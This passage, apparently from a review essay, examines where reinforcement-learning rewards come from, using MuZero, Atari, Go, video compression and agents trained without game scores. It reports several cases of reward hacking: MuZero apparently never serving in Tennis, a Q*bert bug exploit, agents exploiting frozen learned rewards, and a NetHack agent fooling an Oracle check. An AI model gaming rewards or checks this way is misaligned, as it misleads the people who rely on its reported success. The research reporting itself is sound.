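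The level of play matters too, because the argument from games is about surpassing the best people. MuZero did that in board games after an enormous amount of practice on exact versions of the games. After two hours of practice, EfficientZero was about as good as a tester who had also just learned the game. Dreamer 4, with no practice in the real game, rarely finished a task that experienced players complete in 20 minutes. EfficientZero and Dreamer 4 show that a program can learn with little use of the game program, but not yet that it can reach superhuman skill that way.

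## Where the reward comes from and what it does in training

MuZero learns to obtain a reward that comes from outside the system. For every game it played, people had already decided what counts as success and written code to compute it. This took little work in Go, more in Atari, and still more when engineers applied MuZero to a task outside games.

### Scoring a game of Go

A chess program can recognise checkmate and return +1 or −1. Go is harder to score. A game between humans ends when both players pass. They then agree which remaining stones are dead, meaning the opponent could capture them if play continued, and remove those stones before counting.

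A training program cannot settle the result of a Go game by agreement, as human players do. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, points out that the winner is less clear-cut than a reward of +1 or −1 makes it seem, and that AlphaGo and its successors trained with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a computable score for any game. Under these rules, which require no agreement, each player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point that connects only to their stones. A stone that human players would remove as dead still counts unless the opponent captures it before the game ends.

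According to Mathewson, the rule sets for Go differ only in a few rare cases. People therefore had to choose among them, but this required no skill at Go. Someone who can count stones can write the scoring rule without knowing which moves lead to a good count, so a reward written by people did not limit the program to human-level play.

### Reading the score of an Atari game

MuZero's Atari games ran in the Arcade Learning Environment, a software package that turns old console games into tests for learning programs. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes a layer of code between the game and the agent that identifies the score and detects the end of the game. The reward is defined separately for each game, usually as the change in score from one frame to the next, so a rise from 1,200 to 1,250 gives a reward of 50. To add a game, somebody has to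 write its reward function and its end condition.

The Farama Foundation's *Game Integration* explains how to add a game to a related toolkit. The person adding the game supplies a starting state, a reward function, an end condition and a file listing the memory addresses of the game's variables. The agent receives the reward as a separate number, so it does not need to read the score from the screen.

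The games' original designers decided what earns points and how often. Bellemare and colleagues consider this an advantage, because researchers could not tailor the games to their own algorithms. The designers' choices also help the agent in most games, since designers who want to keep people playing give them points early. In Ms. Pac-Man, even random play earns points, so a learning program has rewards to learn from in its first game.

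### The reward problem

Most research on reinforcement learning asks how an agent can best obtain a reward that it is given. Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes this from the reward problem, which is where that reward comes from. In every environment that Mathewson knows of, it comes from people. This has worked so far because people also built the environments, but Mathewson notes that "we do not program the world".

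One of Mathewson's examples, the team game Dota 2, shows how much harder the task becomes in more complicated games. OpenAI's programmers combined many signals from the game into one reward, using weights that experts on the game chose at the start of the project. An agent they trained only on wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress levelled off for a while midway through training.

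Sony's researchers built an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo and at first rewarded it for progress around the track. It learned to follow fast opponents instead of overtaking them, since this earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. The researchers had to watch the agent race to discover that this reward was wrong, and they then added a reward for passing other cars.

Humans supplied the rewards in both Go and Dota, but the two cases bear differently on the argument from games. Rewarding a win in Go gives no guidance on how to win, so human judgment set no ceiling, as premise 2 requires. The reward weights in Dota reflected experts' opinions about what leads to a win. Those opinions sped up learning, but mistaken ones could also have steered the agent away from better play. The more guidance a reward contains, the more the resulting skill depends on human judgment.

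### What MuZero would learn without any reward

Suppose a game ran as usual but returned a reward of 0 after every action, including the last. The following prediction of what would happen is derived from MuZero's formulas, not from an experiment.

The value targets come first. In board games, the target is the final result, so it would be 0 for every position. In Atari, it is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after them:

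zₜ = 0 + γ¹⁰·νₜ₊₁₀ ≈ 0.97·νₜ₊₁₀

Without a reward, MuZero's training targets would start at 0 and stay there, because its first network predicts 0 everywhere. If the network started with other values, training would keep shrinking them towards zero. Once its predicted rewards reached zero, the search's estimate would be an average of the network's own discounted values, so no target could exceed 97% of the largest value the network predicts.

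The search would then have no reason to prefer one action to another. All values of Q would be equal, and the other parts of the selection formula that all actions share would make no difference. The search would pick whichever action had the highest

P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

where P is the prior and N the number of visits so far. With priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, ten visits would divide 5, 3 and 2. (Many parliaments use the same rule, the D'Hondt method, to allot seats in proportion to votes.) Apart from rounding, the share of visits would equal the prior.

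Those visits are also the policy target, so MuZero would train its policy to predict what the policy already predicted. The policy would change only because of the random noise that MuZero mixes into the priors at the root. On average, this noise is equal across legal actions, so it would slowly pull the policy towards equal probabilities, which the first network already has. MuZero would therefore still play at random after a million training steps.

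A real network would not predict exactly zero. In Atari, the search rescales its values to fill the range from 0 to 1, so it might strongly favour one action over another whose predicted value is only a millionth of a point lower. The policy could then drift away from equal probabilities, but it would be no more likely to drift towards good play than towards bad.

The effect on the learned model differs between Atari and board games. In Atari, the three correct predictions would be the same in every situation: equal probabilities for all actions, a value of 0 and a reward of 0. A network could make these predictions from one constant hidden state, the same for every screen and after every action. Such a model of Ms. Pac-Man would contain no ghosts or walls, but training could not improve on it. The network might still keep some accidental traces of the screen, but no part of the loss would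 favour a model that represented what the actions do.

In board games, MuZero would still receive the list of legal moves, so illegal moves at the real position would have probability 0 in the policy target. MuZero also learns to predict the policy up to five moves ahead, and to do this well, the network has to work out which moves will be legal by then. In Go, a point becomes playable again when the opponent captures the stone on it, so the hidden state would have to track stones and captures. In chess, the legal moves depend on the position of nearly every piece.

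A chess-playing MuZero with no reward could therefore learn much about how pieces move, at least in positions that arise in random play, but its value estimates would not distinguish giving checkmate from being checkmated. In Atari, where every action is always allowed, the model depends on the reward for everything it learns about the game, either directly or through the values and policies learned from it.

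A model trained to predict observations can learn from them as well as from the reward. Dreamer's model learns to reconstruct the screen, and Dreamer 4 learned most of what it could predict about *Minecraft* from video. Even if every reward were zero, such a model could still learn that a ball bounces off a paddle, because a constant hidden state could not reproduce a moving ball. Predicting observations can therefore replace the reward for learning the dynamics, but it does not give the agent a goal, such as keeping the ball in play.

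### Six games that MuZero failed to learn

*Montezuma's Revenge* comes close to this case because the player has to climb ladders and avoid dangers for some time before scoring any points. Until an agent first scores, its records look just like those from a game with no reward. MuZero averaged 0.00 over 1,000 test episodes, so it did not score in any of them.

It was one of six games in which MuZero scored lower than the human tester. The table gives average scores from Schrittwieser and colleagues and from *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020). The "R2D2 variant" is a version of R2D2 that can adjust how heavily it discounts later rewards.

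| Game | Random play | Human tester | MuZero | R2D2 variant | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 3,000 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 | 18,756 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 | 40,700 | 79,716 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 | 2,259 | 2,624 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 | −3,851 | −4,203 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 | 67,306 | 44,200 |

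Badia and colleagues attribute the failures to two causes. In the first four games, a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first positive reward. In Skiing and Solaris, rewards come so long after the actions that led to them that it is hard to tell which actions those were.

Skiing is the clearest example of the second cause. The player races downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time. According to Badia and colleagues, the reward comes only at the end and depends on that time. A penalty 1,000 actions away (about 67 seconds of play) keeps only 5% of its weight under MuZero's discount of 0.997 per action, but would keep 90% under a discount of 0.9999. A strong discount also shrinks a penalty more the longer the player delays it. This may be why MuZero, and the original R2D2 with the same discount, did worse in Skiing than random play.

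Random play earns more than 1,200 points in Solaris, a space combat game, so rewards are not rare there. R2D2 reached about 52,500 points when Badia and colleagues trained it on sequences of 160 steps instead of 80.

The R2D2 variant learns only from the game's score, and it beat the human tester in Venture, Skiing and Solaris. Even the original R2D2 scored 1,971 points in Venture, where MuZero scored almost none. The score in those three games therefore contained enough information for a program to learn from, so MuZero's failure must have had causes other than rare rewards, such as its discount or the way it explores. MuZero explores only by choosing some of its actions at random and adding noise to the priors.

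In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, the variant fell short too. Agent57 passed the human tester in all three with the help of an *intrinsic reward*, which is a reward that the agent computes from its own experience. The total reward is

r = rᵉ + β·rⁱ

Here rᵉ is the change in the game's score and rⁱ is the intrinsic reward, which is higher when a screen is unlike those from earlier in the same episode. It can be up to five times higher if the screen is also unlike those from earlier in training. This reward leads the agent to points it would otherwise not find. Agent57 learns 32 policies with different weights β, from 0 for a policy trained only on the game's score to 0.3 for the most exploratory. A separate controller chooses a policy for each episode and favours those that have recently brought the highest game scores, so the game's score determines how much the agent explores.

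An experiment in a simple grid world shows why the score has to keep that role. Badia and colleagues placed a coin in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. Touching the coin was the only way to earn the external reward, but it also ended the episode, so an agent with a strong preference for new squares does best to avoid the coin and visit the rest of the room. The same conflict arose in the Atari game Surround, where trapping the opponent earns a point but returns the player to the familiar starting position. An earlier agent that used the same intrinsic reward played Surround no better than at random.

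Agent57 was the first program to beat the tester in every game. It did so within 5 billion frames in 51 of them but needed 78 billion for Skiing, nearly four times as many as MuZero used on any game. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEME, an improved version of Agent57 that beat the tester in every game within 390 million frames, which is still about 75 days of continuous play.

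Kapturowski and colleagues note that MuZero and similar search-based agents have the highest average scores in Atari but are weak in games where exploration is hard. Go-Explore, another program that passed the human level in all the games, avoided this weakness by using a simplified description of the screen designed specifically for Atari.

Better exploration can therefore overcome the problem of rare rewards, at least in a simulator that allows billions of attempts. But all these programs still needed the game to award points when they finally did something right. Without those points, a program could reach the goal and not learn that it had done so.

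### When the score misses the point

In Tennis, MuZero scored exactly 0.00. Random play averages −23.84 and the human tester −8.27, so MuZero's human-normalised score is

(0 + 23.84) / (−8.27 + 23.84) = 153%

By this measure MuZero is 1.5 times as good as the tester at Tennis, but it probably achieved the score by not playing. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, which documents the current version of the Atari software, Tennis stays frozen until the player presses the fire button to serve. Until then, the game gives no reward and never ends. Bellemare and colleagues warned in 2012 that an agent could put off serving forever, and they included an option to end games after a fixed number of frames. In their tests, an agent that did nothing scored better at Tennis than any of their learning programs.

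Neither source describes how MuZero played, but its results from other starting positions fit this explanation. When Schrittwieser and colleagues started the game from positions that human experts had reached, MuZero averaged −2.30. If some of those games were already under way, MuZero could have lost a few points before stopping play.

MuZero could have learned this because a beginner loses nearly every point when it serves and can avoid losing any by never serving. To score above 0, a player has to learn to serve, return the ball and win points, and until then every attempt scores worse than standing still. Programs can learn to win, since Ape-X and Agent57 both scored about 24. If MuZero did not serve, it beat the tester without playing in one of the 51 games counted as wins. Its score of 0 in Pitfall! may have a similar explanation, because random play loses points there.

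Better exploration would fix the problem in Tennis, where winning earns a higher score than refusing to serve, but it would not help in games where the score rewards the wrong behaviour. In 2018, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter reported that an agent trained by an evolutionary method had found a bug in Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. After the first level, the agent made a series of apparently aimless jumps, the cubes began to blink, and it received close to a million points without moving on to the next level. A stronger learner would be more likely to find and exploit this bug because doing so earns such a high score.

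A person watching either game would notice at once that something was wrong, but the programs received only the score, and they had scored well.

### A reward for compressing video

Video compression has no built-in score, so Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues at DeepMind and Google made one in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022). VP9 is a video format that many streaming services use. Its encoder gives each frame a number from 0 to 255 that sets how coarsely to store it. A lower number preserves more of the picture but takes more data.

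The aim is to get the best picture quality within a target bitrate (the amount of data per second of video). The encoder therefore has to plan ahead. If a video starts with a person talking and ends with a sports highlight, the encoder should use less data at the start to leave more for the fast movement later. MuZero suits the task because nobody has a simple formula for how the choice for one frame affects the quality and size of the others.

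Software can measure both the quality and the bitrate of a finished video. The engineers measured quality by PSNR, which compares the compressed picture with the original pixel by pixel. They still had to combine the two measurements into one reward. A standard method is to subtract a penalty for exceeding the target:

reward = quality − λ × excess bitrate

No single value of λ suits every video and target. When Mandhane and colleagues tried a method of this kind that adjusts λ during training, MuZero's videos needed about 3.6 times as much data as those from libvpx, the standard VP9 software, for the same quality. MuZero came within 5% of the target bitrate in fewer than 1% of cases.

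They then devised a reward from *self-competition*, in which MuZero tries to beat its own past results. For every combination of video and target bitrate, the system keeps a running average of the quality and of the excess bitrate. When MuZero compresses the video again, the system compares the new result with that average:

1. If the new result or the average exceeds the target, MuZero gets +1 for an excess no larger than the average and −1 for a larger one.
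2. If both are within the target, it gets +1 for quality at least as high as the average and −1 for lower quality.

Suppose the target for a video is 512 kilobits per second, and past attempts have met it with an average quality of 38 decibels. A new attempt at 510 kilobits and 38.4 decibels earns +1. An attempt at 530 kilobits earns −1, whatever its quality. As MuZero improves, the average rises and the reward becomes harder to earn, much as the opponent improves in self-play. The same ±1 works for easy and difficult videos because each video is judged against its own average.

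This reward comes only at the end of a video and contains very little information, so this case partly tests the derivation above. Mandhane and colleagues also trained the network to predict the quality and size of the last compressed frame, and the expected quality and bitrate of the whole video. They found these extra predictions crucial for learning how the encoder behaves, so in this task the reward alone was not enough to teach the model the dynamics.

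MuZero trained on 20,000 short videos with 200 simulations per decision. In the final test on 3,062 five-second clips, it used only its policy network, because search is too slow for a practical encoder. On average, it needed 4.72% less data than libvpx for the same quality. It exceeded the target bitrate in 20% of cases, compared with 64% for libvpx.

A second version saved 6.28%. It replaced quality in the comparison with

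quality − 0.005 × (bitrate − target)

so that MuZero could also earn the reward by using less data when it could not improve the picture. The engineers chose 0.005 because it was roughly the average rate at which extra data improved quality in the training videos.

MuZero outperformed hand-designed compression software without needing examples of good compression. This supports premise 3 of the argument from games, that tasks outside games have outcomes that can be used to train a machine. The engineers still had to decide what counted as a good outcome. They chose the measure of quality, gave the size limit priority over it, and set the trade-off between the two.

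PSNR only approximates how good a video looks to a viewer, so Mandhane and colleagues also evaluated MuZero with VMAF, a measure of perceived quality that was not part of the reward. The savings were smaller with VMAF than with PSNR: 0.53% instead of 4.72% in the first version, and 1.88% instead of 6.28% in the second. The researchers suggest that developers could replace PSNR with VMAF in the reward.

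## Game agents trained without the game's score

In the cases discussed so far, someone wrote code to compute the reward. Researchers have also trained agents on Atari and other games with the score hidden, replacing it with human preferences, ranked recordings of play, curiosity or evaluations by a language model. In simulated robot tasks, they have replaced the reward with a description of the goal. If one of these agents became superhuman without anyone defining success, an external reward would be useful but not necessary.

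None of these agents was MuZero, and most used simpler, model-free algorithms, so a low score does not by itself show that the substitute for the game's score was poor. The fairest comparison, where researchers made it, is with the same algorithm trained on the real score.

### People's choices between short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on seven Atari games with a *learned reward*, which is a reward predicted by a model trained on human comparisons, demonstrations or another AI's judgments. They blacked out the score on the screen. They also withheld the signals for a lost life and the end of a game, because these would have hinted at how well the agent was doing.

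Contractors watched pairs of clips of the agent's play, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened. A network then adjusted its predicted rewards r̂ to fit their choices, using the formula

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ r̂ in clip 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ in clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ in clip 2)]

If the predicted rewards add up to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second, the formula gives the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred. It is the Elo formula on another scale, where one unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points. If the contractor picks the second clip, training moves the two totals closer together. The agent learned from the predicted rewards, which the network could compute for every moment of play, so the contractors had to judge less than 1% of it.

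Each game took 5,500 choices, or about five hours of work. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on choices made by a program that looked up which clip had earned more points. These agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the real score in Beam Rider and Pong, and eventually in Seaquest and Q*bert, but fell short in Breakout and Space Invaders.

Training on people's choices usually worked about as well as training on choices generated from the game's score, or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained by people did better than the same algorithm trained directly on the score. An agent acting at random rarely passes a car, but people gave the agent credit for getting closer to passing one.

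The contractors played each game for five minutes and received a short guide to good play, which for Pong was to knock the ball past the opponent's paddle and keep it from passing one's own. The researchers had paraphrased the game's scoring in this guide, so the contractors did not have to work out the aim themselves. The method also worked for aims that no game rewards. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices made in less than an hour.

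People had to keep making choices throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the choices at the start, the learned reward captured only part of the real one. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, and its rallies repeated the same sequence over and over.

### Adding an expert's demonstrations

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained the agent to imitate three to nine recorded games played by an expert game tester. The agent then improved using a reward learned from up to 6,800 choices. It trained for 200 million frames per game, as many as MuZero Reanalyze used.

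The table compares the average scores of the expert, the agent, and a similar agent trained on the real score. The system learned the reward from choices between clips, which a program made by consulting the score. It also counted the expert's clips as better than the agent's early ones.

| Game | Expert | Learned reward | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
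| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues count the agent's play as superhuman in two of the nine games, Pong and Enduro. The agent also beat the expert's average in Breakout, but its results varied widely between runs. The expert was not especially strong at these games, losing at Pong by eight points on average.

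The agent trained on the real score beat the expert's average in only four games, so the missing score explains only part of the shortfall. The missing score mattered most in Hero and Seaquest. One reason is that a choice between clips records which is better but not by how much. Choosing an 11-point clip over a 10-point clip is recorded the same way as choosing a 100-point clip over it. In Seaquest, the learned reward did not capture how much more a player earns by bringing rescued divers to the surface than by shooting enemies.

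Ibarz and colleagues also tested choices made by human contractors, whom they told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the contractors did not always do so. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying loses no points, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then gain by letting the ball drop, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

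This bears on premise 2 of the argument from games. People can train an agent to play Pong better than they do if they can see that the ball has passed a paddle, so their judgment doesn't limit how well the agent plays that game. Rewarding what people believe leads to success carries the same risk as it did in Dota, but it helped the agent in Enduro and probably in Beam Rider, where training on people's choices worked better than training on the program's.

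To test how reliable the learned rewards were, Ibarz and colleagues froze several that had produced good agents and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found ways to earn a high predicted reward while their actual scores collapsed. The problem did not persist when the annotator kept making choices during training, because the annotator could mark down a loophole once the agent began to use it. The learned rewards therefore needed repeated correction, unlike a scoring rule for Pong, which can stay the same for billions of frames.

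### Learning from ranked recordings

An agent that imitates a mediocre player will usually be mediocre too. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that avoids this limit by learning from several recordings ranked from worst to best. T-REX looks for a reward that explains the ranking, then trains an agent to earn as much of that reward as possible.

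Suppose three recordings of Breakout end with 5, 15 and 30 bricks destroyed. A reward for each destroyed brick ranks them correctly. The total reward also keeps rising after 30 bricks, so an agent trained on it will try to clear the whole wall, although no recording shows this. Similarly, in Space Invaders, of the screens that Brown and colleagues checked, the one with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact. None of the ranked recordings included such a screen.

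This kind of extrapolation can go wrong, because many rewards fit the same ranking. If the better Breakout players also survived longer, a reward for survival would fit just as well. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

T-REX used 12 recordings per game, which make 66 pairs. It trained the reward network on thousands of shorter excerpts from these pairs, with the score and other indicators hidden, using the same formula as Christiano and colleagues. The table shows the score of the best recording and the average score of the best of three trained agents, first when the recordings were ranked by their real scores and then when online workers ranked them.

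| Game | Best recording | T-REX, ranked by score | T-REX, ranked by workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best recording in seven of the eight games with correct rankings and in five with the workers' rankings, even though the workers picked the wrong recording in 12% to 41% of the pairs, depending on the game. In Q*bert, the agent learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, which no recording had shown.

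But these recordings came from partly trained agents, and most were poor. The expert tester whose demonstrations Ibarz and colleagues used played seven of the same eight games, and T-REX with correct rankings beat that expert's average only in Breakout and Pong. Brown and colleagues also tried recordings of human novices playing five games. T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Ms. Pac-Man or Montezuma's Revenge.

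The score was hidden from the agent, but the agents in the recordings had been trained on it, and the main tests also used it to rank the recordings. T-REX shows that a small amount of information about success can be enough to train a player better than any in the recordings. When workers ranked the recordings instead, they supplied this information themselves, but only after reading a description of the game's goal.

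### Curiosity

Agent57 added a reward for novelty to the score. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, removed the score altogether and trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Their intrinsic reward was the agent's error in predicting what would happen next:

rⁱ = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current screen, a is the action and x′ is the next screen. The function φ reduces a screen to a short list of numbers, and f predicts that list for the next screen. As f learns how part of the game works, its error there shrinks, so the agent has to go somewhere less familiar to get more reward.

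Burda and colleagues also removed the signal for the end of a game, because it can reveal a lot about the score. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every moment the player stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

Agents trained with the best version of curiosity earned more points than random play in about three quarters of the Atari games. In Breakout, each brick the ball destroys makes the wall's pattern more complicated and the next bounce harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. A curious agent therefore tries to keep the ball in play and collects points as a by-product. Another agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, where a player has to survive one level to see the next.

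Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens because game designers lead players through new situations as they make progress. If so, the designers supplied the information about success by building games in which doing well also reveals something new. In some other games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play. In Pong, the agent maximised the number of bounces instead of its points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, their rallies eventually grew so long that the game software malfunctioned.

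*Mega-Reward* (2019) used a higher standard than beating random play. It compared agents trained on another intrinsic reward with professional human players and with a standard algorithm that had access to the score. The agents generally did about as well as that algorithm, although they were strong in some games and weak in others. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to play many Atari games without their scores, but the results were well short of MuZero's.

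The researchers still used the score to judge these agents. *BYOL-Explore* (2022), a later study of curiosity, trained agents without the score but reports the highest score each one reached during training. Anyone who wanted to keep the version of an agent that played best would need the score to identify it. Mathewson makes the broader point that if agents did develop their own rewards, people would still have to judge whether the resulting behaviour was intelligent or interesting.

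### The noisy television

Curiosity rewards an agent for its prediction errors, and a well-known weakness is that random events keep producing them. Suppose a television shows a black screen (0) or a white one (1) with equal probability each time the agent changes the channel. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. A corridor that the agent has learned to predict gives it no reward, so the agent will stay at the television and keep changing channels.

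Burda and colleagues set up this situation in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a goal in the room farthest from the start. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while one also rewarded for curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. Adding a television that the agent could control slowed learning drastically, although some agents still succeeded after long training.

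*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to 1991 and describes an early remedy, which was to reward the agent for a fall in its prediction error instead of for the error itself. The agent then gets no reward for watching the television because its predictions never improve.

### Learning a model first and the task later

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) proposed a different remedy, Plan2Explore, in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. They trained five networks to predict what would follow each action and rewarded the agent for going where the predictions differed most. In an unfamiliar room, the predictions differ because the networks started with different parameters and saw the data in a different order. In front of the television, all five eventually predict 0.5, so their disagreement falls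 to zero even though the error remains 0.25.

Plan2Explore also plans its exploration. It simulates sequences of actions inside its learned model and estimates in advance which ones will lead to disagreement, whereas the curious agents of Burda and colleagues could measure how surprising a place was only after visiting it.

After exploring without a task, the agent receives a reward function. It uses this function to label its stored experience with rewards, trains a policy inside the model, and attempts the task without further practice. Sekar and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated control tasks, which the agent saw only as images. The agent performed nearly as well as Dreamer, which received the rewards throughout, and did better at making a one-legged robot hop.

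In another test, the agents controlled a simulated cheetah. Dreamer had trained on rewards for running forward, and its experience was of little use for running backward or flipping in either direction. Plan2Explore had learned the dynamics before anyone chose a goal, and its model supported all four tasks. MuZero's model might be of little use if the scoring changed.

The agent then needs another source of information about success. Plan2Explore explores without a reward, but it still needs one later to learn a task. Sekar and colleagues wrote the reward for running backward, which was the cheetah's backward speed divided by 10 metres per second, capped at 1. They did not test Plan2Explore on games or compare its performance with that of humans.

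### A goal state in place of a reward

For some tasks, a person can show the agent the desired end state. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024), Liu, Tang and Eysenbach gave a simulated robot arm one goal state, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin. The agent received no reward, demonstrations or easier practice goals.

The agent learned through contrastive reinforcement learning. This method pairs a state s and the action a taken there with a later state from the same attempt. One network, φ, turns the state and action into a list of numbers, and another, ψ, does the same for the later state. Training raises the product φ(s, a)·ψ(later state) relative to the products for states from elsewhere in the agent's records, so the agent learns which actions tend to lead to which states. To pursue its goal s\*, it favours actions with a high φ(s, a)·ψ(s\*).

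An attempt that misses the goal still teaches the agent how to reach wherever it ended up. This matters because random actions never solved any of the three robot tasks in 600,000 attempts each. The trained agent first put a lid on a box after about 3,200 attempts on average, moved a block to another bin after 9,300, and put a peg in a hole after 15,900. Before its first success, it learned to move its hand, then to push objects, and finally to pick them up. It also did better than a standard algorithm that received a detailed reward for getting closer to the goal.

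Liu and colleagues do not fully understand why the agent explores so well. When they gave it an impossible goal in a maze, it seemed to head for the goal and got stuck, so the method depends on a goal the agent can reach.

Later work extended the approach to harder tasks. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) increased network depth from the usual four or so layers to as many as 1,024. On simulated walking, maze and manipulation tasks, deeper networks performed between 2 and 50 times as well as four-layer ones. A humanoid with four-layer networks fell or threw itself toward its target, while one with 16 layers walked there upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) gave a team of agents a single goal, and they learned to divide the work.

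A goal state is closely related to a reward. Liu and colleagues point out that, when states are discrete, their objective is the same as maximising a reward of 1 whenever the agent is in the goal state and 0 otherwise. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), which examines why the method explores, therefore describes the problem as having no "explicit" reward function. The advance is that nobody has to write code to measure progress, but the person who picks the goal state still decides what counts as success, and the agent cannot change that choice.

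These experiments measured how often or for how long agents reached their goals. They did not test whether the agents outperformed people, and they included no board games or Atari games.

### A language model's preferences

The judge can also be a machine. *Motif* (2023) used the language model Llama 2 to train an agent for NetHack, a difficult dungeon-exploration game that describes events in short text messages. Llama 2 read pairs of messages and chose the one in each pair that suggested more progress. For example, it chose a message about finding a staircase and a helmet over "It's solid stone." A second network learned a reward from these preferences, using the formula that Christiano and colleagues applied to people's choices, and the agent trained on that reward.

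Asking the language model to compare pairs of situations gives a finer scale than asking it to score each one directly. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of related methods, explains that direct scores may detect success reliably but often fail to show how good a situation is compared with the alternatives.

Llama 2 could judge these messages because it had learned about NetHack from human-written text. A weaker model, FLAN-T5, described NetHack as a first-person shooter, so it would have been a poor judge. Researchers can also state the aim in the prompt. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024), the NetHack prompt includes an instruction to prefer agents that "maximize the score in the game", for instance by killing monsters or collecting gold. The language model then does the contractors' work, but people still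 define success.

One of Motif's tests was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of unexpected solutions found by AI systems, recounts how the agent learned to take a drug that made its character hallucinate, so that other creatures could look like the Oracle. The game software checked only whether an Oracle symbol was next to the agent, so it reported success. The mistake was in the hand-written test, not in the language model's preferences. Motif's researchers suspected that those preferences had led the agent to explore more deeply and so discover rarer features of the game.

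Later versions changed how the preferences enter training. *MaestroMotif* (2024) used them to teach separate skills, and *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) collected the language model's judgments while the agent was playing. The second study also trained agents without any reward from the game and measured how far they progressed. It compared its method with three other training methods, but this comparison cannot establish superhuman play.

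### Chess without its scoring rule

None of these experiments removed the scoring rule from chess, Go or shogi, where the evidence for MuZero's superhuman play is strongest. Their results still suggest what each substitute for the score would do in chess.

People with no skill at chess could compare final positions and choose the side that had given checkmate. A network trained on a few thousand such choices might still mistake some other positions for checkmate. Agents in Atari exploited frozen rewards, so a strong search would probably find those positions. If people compared positions from the middle of a game, the program would learn their opinions about who was ahead.

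Ranking recorded games by their results would apply the scoring rule in advance. A language model could also identify the winner, because its training text includes the rule that checkmate wins. A single goal state would not be enough, since checkmate can occur in an enormous number of positions. Somebody would have to give the agent a test that recognises all of them, which would be the scoring rule.

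A chess program trained on curiosity alone would need no information about winning. But every finished game returns it to the opening position, which it has seen more often than any other. If it played both sides, it would therefore have a reason to avoid checkmate and prolong the game, as the agents in Pong prolonged their rallies.

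## Language-model agents given no rules or no outside reward

Agents trained without a score usually needed millions of frames of practice in a single game. Language models start with knowledge from human writing, and since March 2026 researchers have tested whether the models can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game and win within a few dozen moves. Other researchers have trained language models without an outside reward by letting them grade their own answers.

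### A game with no instructions

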